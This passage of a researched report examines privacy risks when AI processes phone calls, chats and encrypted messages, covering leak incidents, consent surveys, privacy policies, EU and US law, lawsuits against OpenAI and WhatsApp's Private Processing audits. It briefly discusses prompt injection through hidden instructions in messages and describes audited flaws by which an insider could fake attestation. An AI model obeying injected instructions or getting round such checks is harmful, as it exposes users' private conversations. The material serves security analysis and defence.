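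In Florida, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man who had told ChatGPT several times that he meant to hurt a former girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. The case is a fair argument for some monitoring, since the alert may have prevented violence. But this monitoring also means that OpenAI's staff can read conversations that its software flags. The company has not disclosed how often it reports users to the police.

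OpenAI handed over data from more than 80 accounts in response to requests from governments and police in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Jarin and colleagues cite roughly 900 million weekly users, so this is about one account in eleven million. The risk from this route is tiny but growing. The count excludes conversations that police find on a suspect's phone or that one side in a lawsuit demands from the other.

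Deleting a conversation does not always erase it from the provider's records. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Mireshghallah and Li point out that the order affected millions of people who had no part in the dispute.

The same reasoning applies to phone calls. An ordinary call leaves the operator with only metadata, so a court has to ask the two people what they discussed. An assistant that stores a summary creates a record of the conversation. If the operator keeps it for six months, as LG Uplus did, a court or the police may be able to demand it during that time. They could demand much less from Telekom if it keeps its promise about deleting business calls.

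### Why incidents give no rate

Each of these cases shows that a certain kind of harm can happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires both the number of people affected and the number who could have been affected. LG Uplus published the number affected for a single accident. Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the Copilot fault affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*.

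The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry on the Copilot fault, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), the fault "led to privacy breaches". Microsoft denies that anybody saw information they were not entitled to see. A simple count of entries would give this case the same weight as Iruda, where strangers received other people's private messages.

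Known leaks also overrepresent the kinds that people can easily recognise. Users or customers noticed the problem with Iruda, ixi-O and Copilot because the exposed material was easy to recognise. A summary of a stranger's call, for example, is obviously somebody else's. But if a model repeats a memorised phone number in an otherwise ordinary answer, the reader may well assume that the model made it up.

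Suppose there have been $k$ leaks through memorisation, and each has a probability $q$ that somebody notices it, traces it to the training data and makes it public. The chance that no case is publicly known is

$$\Pr[\text{no public case}] = (1-q)^k$$

If ten leaks occurred and each independently had a 5% chance of being published, the chance that none would be published is about 60%. A lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that deployed models do not leak memorised data.

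Telecom operators seldom publish details of their breaches, but LG Uplus gave the number of people affected by the ixi-O leak, the hours it lasted and its cause. A limited search found no public case in which a network operator's model reproduced memorised subscriber data. The ixi-O leak exposed model-written text about real subscribers, but the server delivered that text from storage. Iruda involved training data from a messaging service, but its developer was not a network operator and the chatbot copied replies from a database.

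If an answer to one user contained another customer's number, the operator could usually identify the cause from its logs. If the number was in the prompt, or in a record the software added to it, the fault lies in retrieval, storage or permissions. If it was in neither but appears in the fine-tuning data, memorisation is the most likely explanation, although the model could still have guessed a number with a predictable pattern. The investigation needs a complete log of prompts and answers, which can itself leak private conversations.

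## Consent: surveys, company policies and court cases

LG Uplus cited customers' consent to defend storing call summaries. In a separate case, the Korean regulator found that Scatter Lab lacked valid consent for Iruda. Consent can justify such uses only if people understand roughly what will happen, have a real choice and agree in a form that the law recognises. These conditions are harder to meet when only one of the two people in a conversation is the company's customer.

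### Can people predict what a model will infer?

People who agree to let a model read a message may not know what the model can infer from it. Wang and Feamster tested this in the summer of 2025, in the same survey in which 240 Americans tried to rewrite texts. Each participant read four short invented comments. A model could infer exactly one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth, from each comment, and participants rated how likely each of the eight was to be inferred.

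On average, participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ticking. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none. Frequent chatbot users did no better than occasional ones.

Anyone who marked every attribute as likely would have got a perfect result on this measure, so Wang and Feamster also calculated a score that rewards ruling out the wrong ones:

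$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{c}{7}\right)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the participant recognised the right attribute and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of the other seven that the participant correctly marked as unlikely. The average was 0.58. Wang and Feamster compare this with 0.4 for random ticking, but a participant who marked everything as likely, or everything as unlikely, would score 0.5. By that standard, participants showed very little ability to tell what a text reveals.

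Once participants learned the answer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four attributes they saw, and 28% were not at all concerned about any of them. The comments were invented and about somebody else, which probably lowered concern. However, participants had already learned from the practice question that the study was about privacy, which probably raised it.

### A poll of Indian phone customers

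The survey most closely related to telecom networks comes from LocalCircles, an Indian online polling platform. In its main result, reported by the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) in December, 58% of respondents were uneasy about telecom companies using AI to analyse calls, messages and data, 28% were at ease and 14% had no clear opinion.

The poll drew more than 88,000 responses from 322 districts, but they probably came from far fewer people. Outlook Business' *69% Respondents Face Call Drop, Connection Issues* describes an earlier LocalCircles poll that reported over 42,000 responses, although only 10,927 people had answered its question about dropped calls. A random sample of even 10,000 people would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but these respondents chose to take part, and 63% were men. The gender imbalance alone matters little. If 52% of men and 68% of women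 were uneasy, the poll would show 58%, and a balanced sample would show 60%. A bigger worry is that people who join a platform for consumer complaints may be warier of companies than other customers are.

A limited search did not find the original questionnaire, so its exact wording is unknown. The wording matters because Patrika's summary groups calls, messages and data into one question. The summary also lists operators' uses of AI, including spam detection, fraud detection and network improvement. Someone may welcome software that identifies spam callers from calling patterns but object to a model that listens to the call.

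Patrika reports that 88% of respondents also wanted the company to tell them when AI affects their service, and 74% wanted human review and a right of appeal whenever an AI decision harms a customer. India's telecom regulator was consulting on this at the time. It published draft guidelines on 30 October and took comments until 27 November, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

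### What developers worry about

Customers can't see how a company handles their messages, so they depend on the judgement of the people who build its systems. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. Harmful uses such as deepfakes came first, with an average rank of 2.72, and attacks that infer or reconstruct data came last, with 3.28. Klymenko and colleagues emphasise how little the developers agreed, and with only 25 participants, the gap is too small to support a firm ranking.

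Seven developers ranked memorisation first and six ranked it last. The risk most closely tied to consent, that companies reuse sensitive prompts for another purpose, received the fewest comments.

Most of the developers had heard of the main safeguards, but few had used any apart from basic ones such as anonymisation. Some called differential privacy the "gold standard", while one thought trusted execution environments impractical at scale. Several complained that they did not know what the law required.

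The researchers found the developers through personal contacts and LinkedIn and sent them the questions in advance, so the answers may be more polished than what developers usually say at work. The answers also predate today's assistants. Developers who volunteer to discuss privacy for an hour are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, which makes the low use of safeguards among them more worrying.

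### Attitudes and behaviour

None of these surveys shows how people actually use privacy settings. Wang and Feamster cite earlier research by Malki and colleagues, who found that people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and often misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would achieve.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), analysed about 2.5 million posts in Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024. A classifier identified 30,240 of them (1.2%) as being about security or privacy, and 43.7% of those concerned what data the companies collect. Some users changed their settings and limited what they shared. Others preferred convenience, or had concluded that companies would get their data anyway.

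People mostly visit such a forum to discuss other things, so the 1.2% does not measure how many users care about privacy. The resigned writers are more informative, because they continue to use the service and would look, in a company's statistics, exactly like satisfied customers who had read the terms and agreed. People who tell a survey they are uneasy may therefore still use a service, and heavy use does not prove that they accept its terms.

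An operator could get better evidence by randomly assigning customers to have an AI feature switched on or off by default. If most people in both groups kept the setting they were given, the default would explain the result better than their preferences would.

### What six privacy policies allowed

Most leading chatbot developers train on conversations unless the user objects, so defaults matter a great deal. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six US companies as they stood in May 2025, and also included Anthropic's later switch to training by default. The table follows their coding of the documents.

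| Company | Trains on chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they rely on a notice in the chatbot window because the written policies did not mention AI training. Their findings on Google conflict, since they list an opt-out in their table but write in the text that Google offers no clear way to reach one. Ordinary users have little chance of working out what these companies do with their chats if trained researchers struggle to.

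Retention periods varied widely. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but if human reviewers had seen a chat, it kept that chat for three years, disconnected from the user's account. King and colleagues found that every company seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

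Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Business customers generally got better terms, with their data left out of training unless they opted in. Telekom's promises for its business and consumer call assistants follow the same pattern.

The analysis covers companies' written policies, which change often and may be stricter or looser than what the companies do. Its most durable finding may be that the information was scattered. King and colleagues had to read six documents to understand what OpenAI did with chats. They doubt that companies comply with California's privacy law, which requires a comprehensive policy, when important facts appear only in help pages.

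### Confidentiality of communications in the EU

European law protects phone calls more strictly than most other personal data. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that one person's consent is not enough. The rule covers both content and metadata, and since December 2020 it has applied to messaging apps and email as well as telephony.

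Exceptions allow operators to store a message for as long as delivery requires, and national law may also allow businesses to record calls as evidence of a transaction. Operators must delete or anonymise metadata once they no longer need it to carry the communication. They may keep it for billing, but need consent to use it for marketing or extra services. The directive lists fraud detection among the tasks for which staff may handle metadata, so using a model to detect fraud in call records is easier to justify legally than using one to find sales opportunities.

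A conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside these rules, because they protect exchanges between people. If a woman sends her sister a message on WhatsApp, the directive protects it in transit, but once the sister pastes it into ChatGPT, OpenAI has to comply only with general data protection law.

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and three of the six possible bases matter here:

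- Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.
- A contract covers what a company needs to do for its own customer. It does not cover the friend on the other end of the line, who has no contract with the company for this service.
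- Legitimate interests cover uses for which a company has a lawful purpose, needs the data, and can show that the other person's interests do not outweigh its own. People can object.

Information about health, religion, sex life and a few other subjects has extra protection, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it. A company cannot know in advance whether a call will include such information.

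AI developers prefer to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis because it does not require them to ask people for consent. But the ePrivacy rules separately require consent for using the content of calls and messages, and relying on legitimate interests does not remove that duty. An operator therefore has less freedom to train on calls than a chatbot company has to train on chats.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

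The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so if a model trained on customers' calls were anonymous, the operator could use it without giving customers any rights over it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that models are not always anonymous (Opinion 28/2024).

Under the Board's test, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should also look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

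Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a very different position in a discussion paper that July, arguing that a language model stores only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On this view, the model itself contains no personal data, although its training and outputs may involve some. The Board's view fits the experiments better, because a model that can complete a customer's nine-digit number from a short prompt does, for the customer's purposes, contain that number, however it is encoded.

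The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and a good average test result is weak evidence that a model meets the standard. If an operator tested its call summariser with canaries and found low exposure, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the canaries resembled real call data and whether the tests covered different timings, as OpenAI's researchers advise. A model that only a few employees can query may meet the standard more easily than one open to the public, because fewer people can attack it.

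A model that fails the anonymity test is itself personal data, so customers may have a right to have their details erased from it. The unlearning experiments suggest that this is very difficult to do without harming the rest of the model. The Board adds that regulators may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data set or even the model. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to demand proof of anonymity, since developers have much to gain from claiming it.

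### Reform in Brussels

In 2017, the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. It would have set rules for services that process the content of messages at a user's request. The member states' 2021 version would have required only one user's consent for a service that user requested for purely individual use, provided it did not harm the other person's rights. This rule would have suited private call summaries well. But negotiations stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

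In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrower changes, known as the Digital Omnibus. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, provided people have an unconditional right to object. This would not apply where another law explicitly requires consent, so the rule on calls and messages would stay largely as it is. The proposal would also specify that information is not personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. This could help a firm that receives transcripts without names, although the earlier experiments show how much such transcripts can still reveal. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and they can change it first.

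### Wiretap law and call records in the United States

American federal law is much more permissive about recording. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the content of a communication, but allows it if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrongful act. A customer who switches on an assistant can therefore usually consent for the whole call.

About a dozen states require consent from everyone on a call. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, from 1967, is the most important of these laws because it lets people sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. Damages for 10,000 calls could reach $50 million. The act exempts what telephone companies do to run their services, but it is debatable whether this covers an optional AI assistant.

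Call records come under a different law, Section 222 of the Communications Act. It protects "customer proprietary network information", which includes whom a customer calls, when, from where and for how long. An operator may use this information to provide the service, send bills and prevent fraud, but most other uses require the customer's approval. For some marketing of its own communications services, the operator can treat a failure to object as approval. Most disclosure to outsiders requires the customer to opt in. These rules do not protect the content of a call or apply to chatbot companies, which are not telephone operators.

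### Ambriz v. Google

A California case tests how wiretap law applies when a company uses another company's AI on its customer calls. The plaintiffs had phoned the customer service lines of companies including the phone operator Verizon. They allege that Google's call-centre software monitored and transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents, and that nobody had told the callers.

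The companies were parties to the calls, so the dispute is about Google's role. Some courts treat a supplier as the company's tool, much like a tape recorder, as long as it does not use the recordings for itself. Others treat a supplier as an outsider that needs the caller's consent if it is capable of using the recordings for its own purposes, even if it does not.

In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. Google's terms said that it would not train its models on customers' data without their permission, but needing permission did not make it incapable of doing so. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

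The capability test is hard on suppliers because almost any cloud company could misuse the data it processes. The argument for it is that callers cannot see what a supplier does afterwards, so they could almost never enforce a rule that depended on actual misuse. Under this test, a phone operator with an outside AI supplier gains less from a promise not to train on calls than from a design that prevents the supplier from reading them.

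In July 2026, however, another California judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of secretly tracking private emails, chats and video calls through its Gemini assistant, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed or what harm they might face. Users can seldom provide such details because the company has the logs. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

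### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Consent is a central issue in several privacy suits against OpenAI. In one, a ChatGPT user alleges that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August, OpenAI asked a federal judge in southern California to dismiss the case. It argued that her claims are "barred because she consented" to terms and a privacy policy which tell users that the company may disclose their prompts to others (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A limited search found no ruling on this request.

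If a policy openly describes a practice and a user clicks to accept it, a court may well hold her to it, and few online services could operate if agreement counted only when users had read every line. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for California held in *Calhoun v. Google* that judges should ask whether a reasonable user reading the terms would understand what she was agreeing to. That standard is harder to meet, especially for a company whose practices King and colleagues could piece together only from six documents.

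A second dispute concerns human review of users' chats. In September, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive personal information. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that the reviewers work for outside firms and see anonymised chats, though OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible.

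Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI the same month. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are and that outsiders review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI can answer that its policies already mentioned human review. King and colleagues found this disclosure in 2025, along with advice not to enter anything users would not want others to see. The court may have to decide whether a warning in a help page is enough when OpenAI invites people to discuss almost anything with its product.

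In Europe, the company would also have to show that it had told users about the recipients of their data. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that this duty falls on the company that collects the data. The ruling is most likely *EDPS v SRB*, in which the court held that the collector must name recipients even if those recipients cannot identify anyone. OpenAI would then have to tell users about the contractors even if it removed names from chats before the contractors saw them.

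In the third suit, a parent in Hawaii sued OpenAI on 13 October on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT draws out information about health and family, and that OpenAI trains its models on it without effective parental consent. It also alleges that a child only has to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue" to open an account. The family wants restitution and, unusually, a stake in the company.

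No court had ruled on these claims when Bot Mutiny reported them, but they challenge the weakest part of the consent defence. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's terms are void for minors under California law, which lets minors cancel most contracts even when they knew what they were signing. If the court agrees, it will not matter how clearly the policy was written. Federal law also requires parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from children under 13, although only public authorities can enforce that rule.

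Eight US states sued OpenAI a day later. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as separate but coordinated, with large identical passages and many claims that resemble earlier ones against Meta. They are further allegations, and their number is weak evidence of whether the claims are true.

### One call, two people

Suppose a kitchen fitter in Cologne has opted in to the AI call notes included in her phone plan. She calls a client about a delivery and starts the note-taker, and a voice tells both of them that an AI is taking notes. The client keeps talking. He says the delivery will have to come in the evening because he can't carry anything since his operation and his wife has moved out. A minute later, the fitter has all of this in a summary.

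The fitter's own consent is straightforward, but German law has more than one test for the client's. Recording somebody's private words without authority is a crime, though many German lawyers would say that a person who hears a clear announcement and keeps talking has agreed by implication. Data protection authorities have generally asked for more, such as saying "yes" or pressing a key, because the GDPR requires a clear action. The operation is health information, for which the fitter would normally need explicit consent. The wife cannot consent because she is not on the call.

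The fitter could argue that she has a legitimate interest in accurate notes. That argument is reasonable for the delivery time but much weaker for the separation. She could also argue that the operator is only her tool, like a notepad, so nobody other than the users is recording. This is the European version of the dispute in *Ambriz*, and the directive does not clearly resolve it.

In the United States, the fitter's consent would satisfy federal law. California would also require the client's consent, but its Supreme Court said in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) that a business does not break the recording law if it tells everyone at the outset that it will record. The fitter would therefore probably be safe as long as the recording began only after the announcement. The ruling does not settle whether "taking notes" also tells the client that a supplier may use the recording for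 itself.

Few calls would qualify if both people had to be comfortable with AI analysis. In the Indian poll, 28% of customers were at ease with it. If people's views were independent, both people would be at ease in about 8% of calls ($0.28^2$). Friends and relatives probably have more similar views than this assumes, and some uneasy people would still agree for a particular call. But a rule that counts only the customer's consent can miss many calls in which the other person is not at ease.

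### Should staying on the line count as consent?

The best argument for a spoken announcement is that it informs people far better than a privacy policy does. It comes at the right moment, takes a few seconds and concerns this particular call. The listener can object, change the subject or hang up. Customer service lines have recorded calls for decades, and most people understand the message. The fitter could also have written down everything the client said by hand, and nobody would think she needed his permission. Asking for a spoken "yes" might add little, since people in a hurry agree to almost anything.

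When the other party to a call hears that an AI is taking notes, the announcement leaves out nearly everything they need to decide whether to consent, such as who gets the notes, how long they are kept and whether they are used to train AI. Hanging up is also harder for someone calling a doctor, a landlord or the job centre than for someone selling insurance. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2025) makes a similar point about telecom companies that tie AI features to an essential service, and concludes that such consent is "not truly voluntary". The other party also has no account with the operator, so they cannot see or correct the summary, or withdraw their consent later. Some people will miss the announcement because they are hard of hearing or do not speak the language.

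The comparison with handwritten notes also has limits, because a person would probably have written "deliver after six" and left out the operation and the marriage, while a model may well include both.

If the operator deletes its copy of the notes at once and the customer keeps theirs private, continuing to talk after a clear announcement seems an acceptable sign of agreement, provided people are free to end the call. It is too weak a basis for training a model, storing the notes for a long time or sharing them with other companies, because the announcement gives the listener no reason to expect these uses. Under EU law, an operator that relies on it even for simple notes is taking a considerable risk.

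The operator could avoid much of the problem by asking the other person to say "yes" or press a key, and transcribing only its own customer's side if he doesn't respond. This should be feasible because phone networks usually carry the two directions of a call as separate streams. The notes would be worse, and the customer might still repeat aloud what the other person said. The operator could also text the other person a link to read and delete the summary. That would give him some of the control the customer already has, though he would have to trust that the copy on her phone was deleted too.

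## Audits of private cloud processing for encrypted messages

Consent would matter less if no company could read the conversation. End-to-end encryption in WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage is meant to ensure this, but a large model running on a server needs readable text. Meta, Apple and Google have therefore built cloud systems designed to process messages without letting the company see them. Meta had two security firms examine its system before WhatsApp launched it, and published their reports.

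### What end-to-end encryption promises

Formally, encryption must prevent an outsider from learning anything about a message's content from its ciphertext, the encrypted form of the message. This is stricter than requiring that nobody else can read the message, because it also rules out learning its first letter or whether it contains the word "hospital".

Let $m$ be the message, $c$ the ciphertext and $f(m)$ the answer to any question about the message. For every attacker $A$ with realistic computing power, there must be a guesser $B$ who sees only the length of the message, $|m|$, and does practically as well:

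$$\Pr[A(c, |m|) = f(m)] \leq \Pr[B(|m|) = f(m)] + \text{a negligible amount}$$

The definition does not cover message length or metadata, so WhatsApp can know who wrote to whom and when. It also does not cover what happens after delivery, because no encryption can prevent a recipient from showing a message to somebody else.

A provider that sees a summary of encrypted messages, or a label such as "angry" derived from them, learns something about their content even if the messages themselves stay secret. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* and examine which AI features are still compatible with the confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises.

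Some researchers argue that training a shared model on users' messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. The model's outputs all depend to some degree on its training data, so other users who query it receive outputs derived from messages that nobody sent them. Protecting the training computer does not help, because the finished model still depends on the messages. Differential privacy limits this dependence, but end-to-end encryption as these researchers define it allows none, which corresponds to ε = 0. At that setting the messages cannot influence the model, so there is no reason to train on them. A model that learns from one user's messages and answers only that user can be compatible with end-to-end encryption.

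This follows from the definition, but it does not show how much a particular model would leak. A model trained with a small ε could reveal practically nothing about any one message and still fail the test. Knodel and colleagues accept that such methods are valuable, but argue that differential privacy comes in degrees, while end-to-end encryption either holds or does not.

Whether AI processing is compatible with encrypted messaging depends on where the model runs and what protects the data. A model on the user's own phone is fully compatible. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on ciphertext without decrypting it, is too in principle, but Knodel and colleagues cite an estimated cost of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. The practical option is a trusted execution environment, where the model processes readable text inside protected hardware.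 Knodel and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement on an ordinary cloud service. However, its safety depends on the design and handling of physical machines, while encryption relies on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of scrutiny.

They make four recommendations:

- **Training:** Providers should not train shared models on end-to-end encrypted content.
- **Processing:** Models should run on the device where possible. Elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the system should use a person's content only to fulfil that person's requests.
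- **Disclosure:** A provider should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content of any conversation by default. A footnote is not enough.
- **Opt-in consent:** AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on, and the provider has to consider the other members of a group as well.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) points out in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that the encryption secures a message's delivery but does not govern what happens to it afterwards. Anyone can already paste a friend's message into ChatGPT without breaking the encryption, which could suggest that a built-in button for doing so is no worse. Knodel and colleagues answer that pasting a message is an individual, deliberate choice, whereas a built-in feature makes disclosure routine and comes from the company that promised not to read the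 messages.

That is a good answer on what a company may advertise, but it does not quite explain why AI summaries differ from features that Knodel and colleagues tolerate. A link preview also gives a third party a little of the content. They still count WhatsApp and Signal as end-to-end encrypted "in current practice", because users can turn such features off and the amounts handled are "strictly limited", a term they admit is ambiguous. Their distinction is therefore also one of degree, but a sensible one, since a preview discloses one web address and a summary needs the whole conversation. A strict rule could also backfire if users who can't get a summary in WhatsApp paste the chat into an ordinary chatbot, whose operator can read and store it.

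### One summary, step by step

WhatsApp's system is called Private Processing. The fullest description is Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), last revised on 20 October 2026. Suppose a woman taps the button to summarise 80 unread messages in her family's group chat.

Her phone first has to prove that it runs the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. For this it needs an anonymous credential, which Meta approves without seeing it. In a common form of the technique, the phone turns a random token into a number $T$ and disguises it with a secret number $r$ by sending $T^r$. Meta applies its own secret key $k$ and returns $T^{rk}$. The phone then removes the disguise:

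$$\left(T^{rk}\right)^{1/r} = T^{k}$$

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out $k$ from the result. When the phone later presents the token with $T^k$, Meta can confirm that it approved the token but cannot tell which user received it. The method would fail if Meta secretly used a different key for each person, so phones get the information for checking Meta's key from an outside company, Fastly.

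The next step hides the phone's internet address. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to a relay that Fastly runs. Fastly sees the address but cannot read the request. It removes the address and forwards the encrypted request to Meta, which checks the credential and picks a server without knowing who sent it.

The software on that server runs in a trusted execution environment. An AMD processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with a key that neither the rest of the computer nor its administrator should be able to obtain. Nvidia chips with a similar protected mode run the language model.

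The phone does not send any messages until it has checked the server by remote attestation. The processor produces a signed report that contains:

- a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anybody alters the code,
- the versions of the processor's own internal software,
- a fingerprint of the key for this connection, so that nobody else can take it over,
- a fingerprint of further evidence, including a random number the phone has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

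Each processor signs with its own key, and AMD's certificates confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The phone also checks that the internet company Cloudflare has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log and that Meta has not withdrawn that version. If a check fails, the phone refuses the connection.

The log lets researchers compare what runs on the servers with the programs Meta releases to them. Meta keeps the language models and their standing instructions private, but the log includes their fingerprints. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list kept by Cloudflare, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders detect changes to old entries. Researchers therefore have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

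After the checks, the phone encrypts the 80 messages so that only the chosen environment can read them. In the version the auditors examined in 2025, the batch contained the text, the senders' display names and the phone's country setting, but no pictures or sound. One model writes the summary and another checks it against Meta's standards. The environment then sends back the reply, encrypted with a key that only it and the phone hold.

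The software does not write the messages to a database, and it clears the model's working memory with each request. The connection keys are temporary, so somebody who seized the server later could not use it to decrypt recorded traffic. Only log entries that match approved patterns can leave the protected area.

### Exceptions in the October 2026 version

Meta describes an exception to this route. For some features, the phone contacts the server directly after the anonymous selection, and Meta may then see the phone's internet address. Meta relies on random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to prevent anyone from steering a particular person to a compromised machine.

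Random selection makes targeting harder, but a frequent user will meet many servers. If one of $N$ servers is compromised, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests reaches it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If there were 1,000 servers, a number chosen only for illustration, and one was compromised, a single request would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it. With three requests a day for a year, the chance that at least one would reach it is about two in three. The attacker would still have to recognise the right person, but the display names in a family chat could make that easy.

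The other exception is web search. When a user asks the AI about recent news, the model can write a search query and send it in readable form to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity. It allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, shows them to the user and lets the user turn search off. But even a short query can reveal sensitive information, such as the 33-character "side effects metoprolol pregnancy", and the model may draw on the conversation as well as the latest question. A query that reflects a friend's message is derived from that message, so by the strict definition Meta has learned something about its content.

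Web search also conflicts with the document's list of threats. There, Meta dismisses prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a message, saying that features built on Private Processing share data with nobody else. But a search query goes to somebody else, and Meta's section on search gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

### What the auditors found

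The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the summary service in the first half of 2025, as Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025). They made 21 findings, and Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review. Meta had not yet fixed one low-risk problem and accepted the risk of the other four, none rated above low.

Another firm, Trail of Bits, assigned six consultants to the system in February 2025 for a total of 12 weeks' work. They had access to the source code and running machines, and assumed that an attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, which are shown in the table.

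| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Left open | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Some of the serious flaws would have let an attacker pass the phone's checks. In one, the server loaded certain settings after the processor had fingerprinted the software. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run extra code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

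Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes another flaw, which would have let an attacker reuse old attestations. The attestation report did not include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have kept its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta later added the random number.

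The phone also accepted whatever security update version the processor reported, so a compromised processor could have reported a false one. Both audits list this problem, and the phone now checks the version against AMD's signed certificate.

NCC Group found a flaw in the part of the system that hides users' identities. Phones encrypted their requests to Meta's gateway with a public key that Meta itself supplied. Meta could have given one person a different key and used it to recognise that person's requests, even though they passed through a relay. Fastly now distributes the key.

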